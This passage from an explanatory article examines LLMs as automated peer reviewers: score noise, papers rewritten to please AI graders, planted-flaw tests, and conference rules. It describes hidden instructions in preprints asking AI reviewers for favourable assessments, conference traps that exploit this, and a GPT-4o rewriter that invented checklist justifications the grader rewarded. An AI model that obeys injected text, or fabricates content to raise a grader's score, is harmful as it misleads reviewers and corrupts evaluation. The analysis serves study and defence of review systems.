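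Human scores are so noisy that even a perfect judge would correlate only weakly with them. Suppose each human score is the sum of an opinion that reviewers share and an independent personal error. The correlation between two reviewers, here 0.14, is then the share of the variance that comes from the shared opinion. A judge whose scores matched the shared opinion exactly would correlate with one person's score at only √0.14, or about 0.37. An AI score correlates with one person's score at 0.15, and dividing this by 0.37 gives an estimate of about 0.4 for its correlation with the shared opinion.

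The same model can test whether the AI reviewers agree only because both follow the human reviewers' shared opinion. If so, the correlation of 0.49 between them would mean that each correlates with that opinion at about 0.7, and with a single human score at 0.7 × 0.37, or 0.26. The observed average is 0.15, so the two AI reviewers seem to share something that human reviewers don't. Baumann and colleagues think this is bias from similar training. It could also be a real merit that people overlook, and 60 papers are too few to be sure the gap exists, especially as GPT-5.1 alone reaches 0.26.

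Human scores also matched ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews did, but that comparison favours the human scores because they contributed more to the decisions. The detection tool classified reviews by their text, so some of the scores counted as AI scores may have been chosen by reviewers who used an LLM only to write the text.

*Review Arcade* found slightly better agreement on its 984 papers. Averaged over five sets of instructions, Qwen3.6-35B's scores correlated with human scores at 0.281, while human scores correlated with each other at 0.264. But the study compared each LLM score with the closest human review of the paper, which favors the LLM. Measured against the average human score, the same model's error was 0.74 points on the five-point scale, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have produced an error of only 0.68. The smallest error for any model and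 set of instructions was 0.65, for GPT-OSS-120B, only slightly lower than the error from giving every paper the same score.

A model's scores can correlate with people's and still have a large error if they are consistently too high or too low. A constant error matters little for measuring a gain, because it cancels when the same judge scores both versions. Instability does matter, and when the study ran its four open models three times with the same instructions, at least one score differed for 40.5% of papers.

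Noise among human reviewers would also limit the precision of a blind study of rewritten papers. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two reviewers' ratings of the same paper correlate at 0.18, and each version goes to one new reviewer. The difference between the two versions' ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points from noise alone. With 57 papers, the average difference would have a 95% margin of error of about half a point. If the reviewers' average rose by 0.2, the study could rule out a human-rated gain as large as the 1.2 points in an LLM's ratings. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1,400 papers and 2,800 reviews. A modest study could therefore show that a large gain is mostly undeserved, but it couldn't precisely measure a small deserved part.

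### Tests that need no agreed measure of quality

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by making a change whose effect on quality they already know, such as changing a paper's framing but not its evidence. A clearer version may deserve a higher mark for presentation, but not for soundness, because the experiments and proofs are the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that LLM ratings of soundness rose when only the abstract changed, an increase that is hard to justify as a reward for clarity.

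Researchers can also keep the framing fixed and plant a flaw, such as an invalid step in a proof or a conclusion that contradicts a table. The flaw should lower the score, and people can agree that it made the paper worse without agreeing on how good the paper was originally. The flaw must be visible in the material the judge receives, or the judge cannot detect it.

The two changes are most informative together. A researcher could prepare four versions of a paper, combining the original or new wording with a correct or broken proof. If the judge scores the reworded version with the broken proof higher than the original with the correct one, it gives more weight to wording than to soundness.

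### A checklist with invented answers

A 2024 experiment at the NeurIPS conference kept the papers fixed. NeurIPS authors answer a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper reports error bars and gives access to its code, and justify each answer. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built a GPT-4 assistant that compared these answers with the manuscript. Authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to it, and reviewers never saw the results. In a later survey, over 70% of responding authors found it useful, though inaccuracy was their most common complaint.

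The researchers then tested what might happen if a conference used the assistant to check authors' answers. GPT-4o rewrote the justifications in up to three rounds, using the assistant's feedback, while the papers stayed the same. The researchers kept the highest-scoring version of each justification and had the assistant score it three more times, so a lucky first score could not inflate the result. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

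Some of that rise may be deserved, because a justification that points to the right page makes an answer easier to check. But Goldberg and colleagues found that some of the new justifications were invented, including a description of computing hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder link to a code repository. The assistant gave these full marks, even though it had the manuscript and could have checked the hardware description against it. The researchers give examples but no count, so we can't say how much of the rise came from fabrication.

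Real authors also revised their checklists, and 40 papers were submitted twice. When authors wrote a new justification for an answer, the assistant's verdict improved in 13% of cases and got worse in 5%. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, it improved in 7% and got worse in 12%. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. These authors may have supplied missing information or just written more, and we can't tell which from the assistant's verdict alone.

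### Papers with planted flaws

Goldberg and colleagues describe some early tests that used planted flaws. Liu and Shah (2023) wrote short papers with deliberate errors, and GPT-4 found the error more than half the time. In a similar test on three full papers, it found the error consistently in one, occasionally and only partly in another, and never in the third. These results probably overstate how well an LLM reviewer would catch errors, because the researchers told the model to look for them, while a reviewer has to notice them during a general assessment.

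Liu and Shah also wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one abstract was clearly stronger, and varied the wording in irrelevant ways. GPT-4 chose the stronger abstract no more often than chance. The sample is small and current models are far more capable, but the design separates substance from wording better than most later experiments.

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write whole papers without running any experiments. It used five ways of making unsound work look convincing, separately and all together, including exaggerated results, selective comparisons and a proof with a hidden gap. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers. GPT-5 never saw their reviews, so it had not tuned the papers to these judges.

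To convert scores into decisions, the researchers had the three models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They set one threshold so that the models would accept real papers at about the conference's rate of 32%. Depending on the approach, 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers passed it. Under a looser threshold, at which they estimated that a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance, 49% to 82% passed. Fabricated papers with exaggerated results passed most often under both thresholds.

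The 82% is weaker evidence against the model reviewers than it seems, because very large improvements would be important if they were real, and a reviewer with only the text can't rerun the experiments. Human reviewers might accept such papers too, but none reviewed these. The papers with faulty proofs are a fairer test because the error was in the text. About 35% of them passed the stricter threshold, slightly more than the rate for real submissions. However, Jiang and colleagues did not have the models review the same papers with correct proofs, so we can't tell whether the faulty proofs lowered the scores.

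The models' own comments are stronger evidence. At least one of the three models raised an integrity concern for 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the approach. Most of these concerns came from o3, which still gave an acceptance-level score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. So part of the problem is how a suspicion affects the score, and a model better at finding flaws would not necessarily fix that.

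Jiang and colleagues then mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones and told the reviewer models to check for fabrication. The share of papers with at least one flag rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. These figures combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct. The models' accuracy at detecting fabrication ranged from 45% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. When its only task was detection, o3 caught 98% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 84% of the real ones.

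### Splitting a score gain into parts

Researchers can use several judges to estimate how much of a gain is specific to one of them. Suppose a program rewrites a set of papers to please one LLM reviewer. Three judges then score the papers on the same ten-point scale: that reviewer, a different LLM, and a group of experts who don't know which version they have. All three also score a set of unchanged papers twice.

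| Judge | Gain for unchanged papers | Gain for rewritten papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM that guided the rewriting | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Another LLM | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Blind experts | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Unchanged papers score 0.1 points higher when any judge rescores them, so 0.1 of every gain comes from rescoring. After subtracting this, the rewritten papers gain 1.1 points from the LLM that guided the rewriting, 0.5 from the other LLM and 0.1 from the experts. So 0.6 of the 1.1 points is specific to the first LLM, and another 0.4 appears in both LLMs' scores but not in the experts'. If the experts' judgement represents quality, the remaining 0.1 is real improvement.

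The subtraction works only if a point means the same to every judge, and in practice it doesn't. The GPT reviewers in the study by Baumann and colleagues scored papers far higher than people did, and judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores. One remedy is to have every judge score papers before and after a real improvement, such as adding a missing experiment, and then divide each judge's other score gains by that judge's gain from the improvement.

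The split also assumes that both LLMs fully credit whatever the experts credit, and that the first LLM fully credits whatever the second does. If the experts gave 0.4 for clarity and took off 0.3 for exaggerated claims, their net gain would still be 0.1, and the table would show neither effect. If the second LLM were closely related to the first, they would have more preferences in common, so some of the 0.6 would move into the part that the LLMs share. Experts can also be swayed by polish or miss an improvement, so their 0.1 could be too high or too low.

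*LLM-REVal* reports how four models' scores for LLM-written papers changed after the papers were revised using DeepSeek-R1's reviews. Scores rose by 0.30 points with DeepSeek-R1, 0.19 with Qwen3 and 0.10 with GPT-4o, and did not rise with Gemini 2.5. The average gain across the other three models was about 0.10, so two-thirds of the DeepSeek-R1 gain would be specific to that model. That is probably an overestimate, because DeepSeek-R1 had rejected these papers, and selecting them by its low scores inflates its gain more than the other models' gains.

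In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also used a second AI judge. Their system revises rejected papers and can improve the experiments as well as the text. Because their own AI reviewer both guided and scored the revisions, they had a separate program, Stanford Reviewer, score those that had started from the original human reviews. Stanford Reviewer also gave later revisions higher scores, so the gains weren't entirely specific to the first reviewer, but this doesn't show whether experts would agree.

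Another clue is which kinds of complaint a revision resolves. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea, such as doubts about novelty. Real work would produce this pattern, since new experiments can repair a poor evaluation but can't make an old idea new. Rewriting alone might well produce the opposite, because it is easier to describe an idea as new than to hide a missing experiment. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, which allowed no new experiments, scores levelled off when the main problem was missing evidence, and the rounds that most often succeeded included edits that distinguished the paper from earlier research.

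## Are authors already writing for automated reviewers, and what do the rules say?

Authors have a reason to write for an automated reviewer only if one is likely to read their paper. An automated review was certain at one large conference in 2026, and probably more likely than not at another.

### How often a machine reads a submission

For the 2026 meeting of its major AI conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave an AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked. The system assessed each paper in five stages, using a code interpreter and web search in some of the stages, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

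AAAI clearly labelled these AI reviews and did not use them to replace human reviewers. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, so authors had no machine score to raise. The text could still affect which papers reached the second phase, because the senior committee members who chose them could read it alongside at least two human reviews.

AAAI also ran a voluntary survey and received 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews had their largest advantage in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, and did worst on overemphasising minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view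 of the paper. If that is accurate, authors at AAAI had little to gain from writing for the AI reviewer, though people may not notice how much a review influences them. Some respondents feared that authors would start writing for the AI's preferences, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone had.

At ICLR 2026, reviewers themselves used AI to write reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Papers had about four reviews each, so if the fully AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have had at least one. Baumann and colleagues identified papers with at least one such review, and these would make up 58% of the papers that ICLR accepted or rejected.

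Pangram sells the detector behind the 21% figure, and the published error rates come from the company itself. Emi tested the detector on reviews from 2022 and found that it never labelled a fully human review as fully AI-generated. This test doesn't cover reviewers who reach their own verdict and have an LLM polish the text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a test on 50,156 reviews in which commercial detectors labelled some polished reviews as fully generated. Some of the reviews in the 21% may therefore contain a human judgement.

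Emi argues that reviewers are letting AI judge papers as well as polish reviews, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, which polishing alone would not cause. But reviewers who rely on an LLM may already be more lenient, or may have less time to look for faults. ICLR calls the accuracy of AI detectors "far from perfect". It ran two of them and alerted area chairs only to reviews that both flagged as entirely generated, leaving the chairs to decide whether those reviews were poor.

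AI-assisted reviews may already affect decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study estimated that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Among similar papers, those with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. The study inferred AI use from the text of the reviews, and other differences between the papers could explain the higher acceptance rates.

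The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that the company QED Science used its automated tool to score 57,455 preprints from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. The company's founder, Oded Rechavi, offers the score as a proxy for quality when a paper has no journal or citations to go by. Outsiders can also use the tool, and one critic who ran the company's own white paper through it got a score of 46 out of 100, according to JMIR. A biologist who found the score interesting told The Scientist that nobody should use it to evaluate careers. If committees did use it that way, authors would have a reason to raise their scores and could test their drafts on the tool.

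### The case for AI reviews

Journals have good reasons to want AI reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human reviews from rapidPeer. This Harvard service pays experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before journal submission. Of 74 authors surveyed, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The comparison covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026, in fields from formal modelling to qualitative research.

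Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the anonymised paper and the guidelines given to the human reviewers, and once with specially written instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged the human and AI reviews against each other. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs.

Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair and that the editors preferred it 87% of the time. If each editor judged all ten pairs, that is 26 of 30 judgements, though on only ten papers. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. The work had not been peer reviewed when *Times Higher Education* reported it.

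King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and compared the claims in each review with the manuscript. Musgrave, in the online essay *The Machine Starts*, overlooks these checks in objecting that the judges may have preferred the form of the AI reviews to their substance and that the study didn't test this. Musgrave's complaint about the rubric is stronger. A good human reviewer picks out the few problems that matter most, but rapidPeer calls for comprehensive comments, which are easier for a model to produce because it never tires.

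Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite one on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

Newer models are very good at finding planted errors. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint that reused three clinical papers with deliberate flaws from a 2008 experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the flaws, while the 607 human reviewers in 2008 had found 27%. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, called the comparison a little unfair because an LLM doesn't stop looking, while many of the human reviewers may have stopped once they had found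 a reason to reject the paper.

None of these results shows how AI reviewers perform when authors write for them. Authors in King and Worthington's study had no reason to game an AI review. They sent their drafts to a service that promised human experts, no publication decision depended on the result, and many of the papers were older than ChatGPT. The study therefore has the limitation that Wilder described for tests on past papers.

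It also measured the quality of written comments, whereas the rewriting experiments measured scores. A reviewer can list real faults and still give a score that depends on the wording. Wang and colleagues describe a test by Dycke and Gurevych that compared edits that broke a critical step in a paper's reasoning with harmless surface edits. Their effects on automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly. An author could gain from that weakness even if the automated review was more useful than a human one.

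### Instructions that only a machine would read

The clearest evidence that some authors write for automated reviewers is text in their papers that is hidden from human readers. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit that found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 public preprints. Some of the instructions were to assess the paper favourably, and others were to include particular content in the review. In controlled experiments, hidden instructions have raised some AI reviewers' scores, while other models were much more resistant.

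Authors could defend the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who give papers to an LLM when they shouldn't, and conferences later used hidden text for that purpose. But a trap only has to leave some harmless, recognisable sign in the review. A request for praise also helps the author, whether or not anyone catches the reviewer. Requests for particular content are harder to interpret without knowing what the content was.

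The requests for praise therefore show intent, but in 18 papers at most. That number can't be turned into a rate for all authors, because the audit covered public preprints and a careful author might have removed the text before posting. The count also excludes authors who tried to please an LLM through ordinary wording.

### Ordinary writing with AI

Many authors show their drafts to an AI before submitting them. For STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, Google offered authors feedback from a specialised version of its Gemini model. By the end of the experiment, authors had opted in for more than 80% of the submitted papers, according to Google's account, reproduced in AI Central's *Fixing Science with AI*. Of the more than 120 participants who answered a survey, 97% found the feedback helpful, and one said it had exposed a bug that made their proof "entirely incorrect".

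Repairing that proof improved the paper, whatever the author's motive. The feedback consisted of a summary, possible mistakes and minor corrections, so authors weren't revising to raise a score. The high uptake shows that authors will take a machine's advice, as they would also do if they were writing to get a favorable automated review.

Authors can also use public AI reviewers, including one from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and one from Stanford. On CMU's own benchmark of 78 papers, its tool had a precision (roughly, the share of its criticisms that are sound) of 95.5%, against 59.8% for Stanford's. An author who tries to satisfy every comment from a less precise tool will put much of that effort into invalid complaints, and may unintentionally write for the judge. Emi expects most authors to ask an LLM for a review before submitting, but gives no count.

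The best journal data come from *Organization Science*, which publishes management research. Its editors analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026 in the editorial *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues). Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI involvement, and those with AI scores above 70% were the fastest-growing group. Readability had fallen by 1.28 standard deviations in five years. Papers with more AI writing were harder to read, contained more jargon and were more likely to be rejected.

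These findings don't show that authors were writing for an automated judge. An author may use an LLM to save time, write in a second language or produce more papers, none of which involves testing drafts on a grader. The AI-heavy papers also had fewer hedges and more specific wording. Those changes might raise an LLM reviewer's scores, but they might also just be the model's default style.

If the authors were trying to raise their scores, they were failing on average. Emi found the same pattern at ICLR, where papers with more AI-generated text got worse reviews. But people wrote most of the reviews at both venues, and a paper tuned to an LLM might well do worse with people. Careless authors may also rely more on AI, in which case papers with more AI-generated text would score lower even if that text did no harm.

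A detector can't tell these explanations apart because it classifies the finished text. Two authors could submit papers with equal amounts of AI-written text, one after asking for a single grammar check and the other after eight rounds of revision against an AI reviewer. A third author could make the same changes by hand, and the detector might flag nothing.

### What conferences and publishers allow

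Most conference rules on AI deal with undisclosed AI writing, invented references and reviewers who delegate their work. The 2026 rules differ a good deal. AISTATS is a conference on AI and statistics, and COLM is on language models.

| Venue | Authors | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | Choose whether to require reviewers who use no LLM | No LLM under Policy A; limited help under Policy B |
| ICLR | Must disclose any LLM use and answer for the result | Must disclose any LLM use and answer for the result |
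| NeurIPS | Position-paper track rejects papers it finds to be AI-written | Hidden text in papers to catch reviews written with AI |
| AISTATS | May use AI but remain responsible; hidden requests for favourable reviews are misconduct | May not use LLMs |
| COLM | Must disclose substantive AI help | Must disclose substantive AI help |

ICML's Policy B lets reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and its related work, and to polish their reviews. They may not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, key points, an outline or a full review, according to Mao's *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*. Officially, then, LLMs don't judge papers at ICML, and an author who writes for an LLM judge is counting on a reviewer to break the rules. But Policy B does allow a reviewer to read an LLM's summary of a paper before forming a view, and the paper's presentation could affect that summary.

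During the 2026 cycle, ICLR announced that it rejects papers without review if their authors used LLMs extensively and didn't disclose it. It also rejected papers that cited publications that don't exist, but only after at least three people had checked each case, because the automated checker made many mistakes. For example, the checker had flagged real references whose titles the authors had translated into English.

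NeurIPS was stricter with position papers, which argue for a view. Under its policy on AI use, it rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The organisers relied on an AI detector, and the results depended on how they used it. Wang and colleagues report that the default analysis of whole documents gave 28.2% of the 969 submissions the maximum AI score, while an analysis of short passages gave that score to a much smaller share. Here too, the organisers were judging how the text was produced. They could therefore reject a paper whose author had made no attempt to influence a grader, and accept one that had been carefully tuned for the grader by hand.

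ACL Rolling Review hosts its own assistant for reviewers and limits it to certain tasks. EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, has senior people check possible integrity problems.

The figures for publishers are older. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 count in which 24% of the 100 largest publishers and 87% of 100 highly ranked journals had guidance on generative AI. In 2024, 78 of the top 100 medical journals had guidance, which ranged from prohibition to limited permission. Guides for journals generally call for disclosure, human checking and author responsibility. Detected AI writing has grown at similar rates in journals with and without such policies, so it's unclear whether they change what authors do.

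### Why ICML rejected 497 papers

In March 2026 ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because people who had submitted them had broken a rule on LLM use as reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The rejections had nothing to do with how the papers were written, so they were not a punishment for gaming AI reviewers.

Authors must nominate a *reciprocal reviewer* for each ICML submission, who reviews other people's papers in return. If that person fails in the role, ICML may reject their own papers. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 reciprocal reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, which bans LLMs, and then used one. It had not assigned Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. ICML did not judge the quality of the reviews or the papers, and co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their submissions.

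To catch these reviewers, ICML added hidden text to each paper that told an LLM to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. A person would be very unlikely to use both phrases by chance, and someone also checked every flagged review by hand. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. The method identified 795 reviews by 506 people, including 108 who were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions. Fifty-one of the 506 had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews.

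The 795 reviews made up about 1% of all ICML reviews, far below the 21% estimated for ICLR, but the two figures measure different things. ICML counted only reviews by people who had promised not to use an LLM, then divided by all reviews, including those under Policy B. The trap also caught mainly people who gave the file to an LLM and pasted its answer into the form, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Other reviewers under Policy A probably used LLMs without being caught.

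Despite the formal ban, an author who required Policy A could still get a review by an LLM, and one who had written for an LLM might still have benefited. ICML removed the reviews it caught, which eliminated any benefit from them.

NeurIPS also put hidden text in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers who used LLMs, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Atito called this a "poor mechanism" that would leave the bigger problems of peer review unsolved. Shah, who led ICML's effort, defended it as feasible. An LLM may follow instructions in the paper it is reading, and both conferences relied on this weakness, which authors had tried to exploit in 2025.

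### Edits that no rule forbids

These rules don't fully cover cases like the paper on embedding quality, whose score rose from 3 to 6 with the same two datasets. Its edited version contained no hidden text, so a ban on concealed instructions would not apply. Under ICLR's rules, its authors would have to disclose that they had used an LLM, but the published policy doesn't require them to report how many versions they tried or what scores an AI reviewer gave. Calling the datasets "complementary" is too vague to be a false claim. NeurIPS's position-paper rule might apply to the LLM-written prose, but the authors could avoid it by making the same points in their own words.

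Some edits in the rewriting experiments would break existing rules. Adding an experiment that nobody ran is fabrication, and ICLR's ban on misleading claims could also cover a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. But none of the conference rules described here forbids arranging and wording accurate statements to suit a particular judge, no matter how many rounds of scoring that takes.

A ban would be hard to write. A ban on revising after an AI review would have ruled out the STOC programme, which helped at least one author find a broken proof. A ban on revising in order to raise an AI's score would depend on motive, which chairs can't see, and would also catch authors who had made their papers clearer.

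A proposal by King and Worthington, reported by Times Higher Education, would make writing for an automated reviewer part of the normal process. A journal could stop routinely using human reviews. Authors would instead submit a dossier containing the paper, an AI review produced with the journal's official prompt, and their response to that review. An author could run the prompt on every draft and keep revising until the review was favourable. Unless the journal also asked for the earlier reviews, the editor would see only the one the author chose to send.

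The editor could order another AI review with a private prompt and, if necessary, a human review. The private prompt would help against wording that suits only the official prompt, but less against edits whose gains transfer to other LLM reviewers, as part of the gain did in the rewriting experiments.

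## What makes an automated grader harder to game?

A conference that can't forbid an edit can still make it less worthwhile. It can give the LLM a narrower task, test it before use, combine it with other graders, keep secret which model it uses, or check some papers by hand. Authors can adapt to all of these defences, so the value of each depends on how much it burdens them and how much it burdens everyone else.

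### Checking facts instead of rating papers

An LLM that only checks whether a proof step follows, or whether a cited article exists, has little opportunity to reward framing. Calling two datasets "complementary data regimes" may raise the score an LLM gives a paper, but it doesn't affect whether the paper's references exist. In *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*, Wilder suggests that LLMs may do less harm in such limited roles, such as commenting on specific aspects of soundness before people review the paper. A single grader's preferences then matter less, because nearly everyone agrees that a conference should reject mistaken proofs. Baumann and colleagues think LLMs may be suitable for finding formatting errors and invented references, since a person can quickly confirm the results.

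The main drawback of error-detection tools is false alarms. Baumann and colleagues, citing a 2025 article by Gibney, report false-positive rates "as high as 35%", which they consider too high for tools that influence reviewers. If this means that 35% of the alarms are false, about two in three are right. If it means that the tool flags 35% of sound papers, the share of correct alarms can be much lower. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error and the tool catches 70 of them. It also flags 315 of the 900 sound papers, so only 18% of the flagged papers contain a serious error. With a rate of 5%, it would flag 45 sound papers, and 61% of the flags would be right.

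Newer tools may do better. Fewer than 5% of the criticisms that Carnegie Mellon's reviewing tool made on the university's own benchmark were unsound, but that figure covers criticisms of all kinds.

### A reviewer built to find errors

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) describes an LLM reviewer designed to detect errors rather than imitate human reviews. It goes through the main text three times, first to outline the paper, then to take detailed notes on the evidence and possible gaps, and finally to write the review. Optional components summarise the appendix and search the literature.

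To test it, the researchers had an LLM map how the statements in 257 conference papers support each paper's main claims. They then planted contradictions at different distances from those claims, producing 1,164 altered papers. When the system wrote four reviews of each paper, at least one caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. The choice of model explains part of this lead. The rival systems used GPT models, and one improved considerably when the researchers switched it to the Claude model their own system used.

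The system did much worse on papers that authors had withdrawn because of real errors. It identified the stated error in 16% of them and raised a similar concern in 26%, while the best rival results were 9% and 18%. Many of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, which the systems weren't designed for. Planted errors may also be easier to spot, since human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding text. A paper that passes such a check may still contain a serious error.

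The 70% figure also leaves out false alarms, which become more likely with four reviews. If each review had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, at least one of the four would raise one 34% of the time. In 38 sessions, researchers tried the system on their own manuscripts and agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they responded to, or 68%. This is the closest thing to a measurement of false alarms, but it is only a rough guide because authors may reject valid criticism of their own work.

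Teo and colleagues also tested the system on 50 rejected papers after inserting text meant to influence an LLM. The system's average score rose by 0.26 points, from 6.44 to 6.70, while those of the two rival systems that give scores rose by 0.43 and 1.32. But its score changes had a standard deviation of 1.85, and the researchers found that the inserted text strongly influenced every system. The average rise was small partly because the system noticed the text in eight papers and usually treated it as a severe ethical violation. If those eight scores fell by an average of 3 points, for example, the other 42 must have risen by an average of about 0.9.

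The researchers attribute the detections partly to the input format. The model received each PDF as both text and images, and the inserted text was missing from the images. Comparing the two can expose hidden instructions, but not a reworded abstract, which is the same in both. The experiment didn't include presentation-only edits, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer focused on errors would resist them. Such a reviewer might, since the system's criticisms concentrated on validity, while human reviewers put more emphasis on clarity and novelty. The system costs about $0.50 per review, and a simplified version with comparable performance costs roughly a third as much.

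An author who can run the checker before submission will probably fix some of the errors it finds, which is good. But the author could also reword a faulty step until the checker no longer flags it, or make a claim too vague to check. And if a conference rewards only what a machine can verify, authors will spend less time on the importance and originality of their work, just as the builder in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example stops taking care when only speed earns a bonus.

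### Testing a grader before using it

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* recommends testing graders before deployment with edits that change only a paper's presentation. A grader whose scores or scientific assessments change significantly should have no influence on acceptance. Baumann and colleagues similarly want conferences to try to fool their own systems, including with a single automatic rewrite. Such tests can keep a weak grader from influencing decisions, though they don't fix its weaknesses.

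*Style over Substance?* (2026) shows how to set up part of such a test. It uses 504 papers from ICLR 2026, spread evenly over 21 research areas. Claude Opus 5 does all the rewriting, so differences between graders can't come from different rewriters. The study uses only graders whose training data end before 2026, because later data might include the conference's acceptance decisions. Every grader also reviews ten papers ten times each, to compare the effect of rewriting with the grader's ordinary variation.

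The result of a stability test depends on how hard the testers try to change the scores. A single rewrite raised Claude Sonnet 4's scores by only 0.33 points, but eight rounds of guided revision moved them by 1.53. A conference that tried nothing stronger than a single rewrite and tolerated changes of up to half a point would have approved this grader. The conference also needs to plant flaws in papers and check that scores fall when the science gets worse, because a grader that gives every paper a 5 would pass the stability test.

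Testing costs little compared with running a conference. Reviewing 500 papers three times each before a rewrite and three times each after it takes 3,000 reviews, or $1,500 at $0.50 per review. Eight rounds of revision would bring the total to 13,500 reviews and $6,750, plus the cost of the rewriting.

Developers could game a public test by training a grader to ignore the particular edits in the test while it remains sensitive to others. The dataset for *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* can be updated with new preprints that a model won't have seen, but developers could still tune a grader to the kinds of edit the test uses. Authors will also get better rewriting models, so a grader that passes now may fail a year later.

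The same paper suggests, but doesn't test, scoring soundness from the methods, experiments and results before separately judging the writing. Asking for separate scores for soundness and writing probably isn't enough, because LLM ratings of soundness have risen when only the abstract changed. The grader would have to score soundness without seeing the abstract, introduction or discussion. That would keep reframing in those sections from affecting the score, but authors could move it into the methods section. The grader would also lose the statement of the paper's claims, which it needs to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

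Kaneko suggests that a conference could paraphrase submissions before grading them. This could remove wording that an author had found by trying thousands of versions, but Kaneko calls it a partial mitigation because a good paraphrase would keep the framing. Kaneko also found a possible warning sign of manipulation. Reviews of manipulated papers had higher *perplexity*, meaning that their wording was less predictable to a language model.

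### Why more judges help less than expected

If judges made independent errors, an author would need a text that happened to fool most of them. In practice, language models often make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of *n* judges makes errors with variance σ² and that any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

For independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. The correlated panel is therefore worth

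*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.2, ten judges are worth about 3.6, and no number of judges can be worth more than 5.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this with judges that chose the better of two answers. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from one public benchmark.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
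|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

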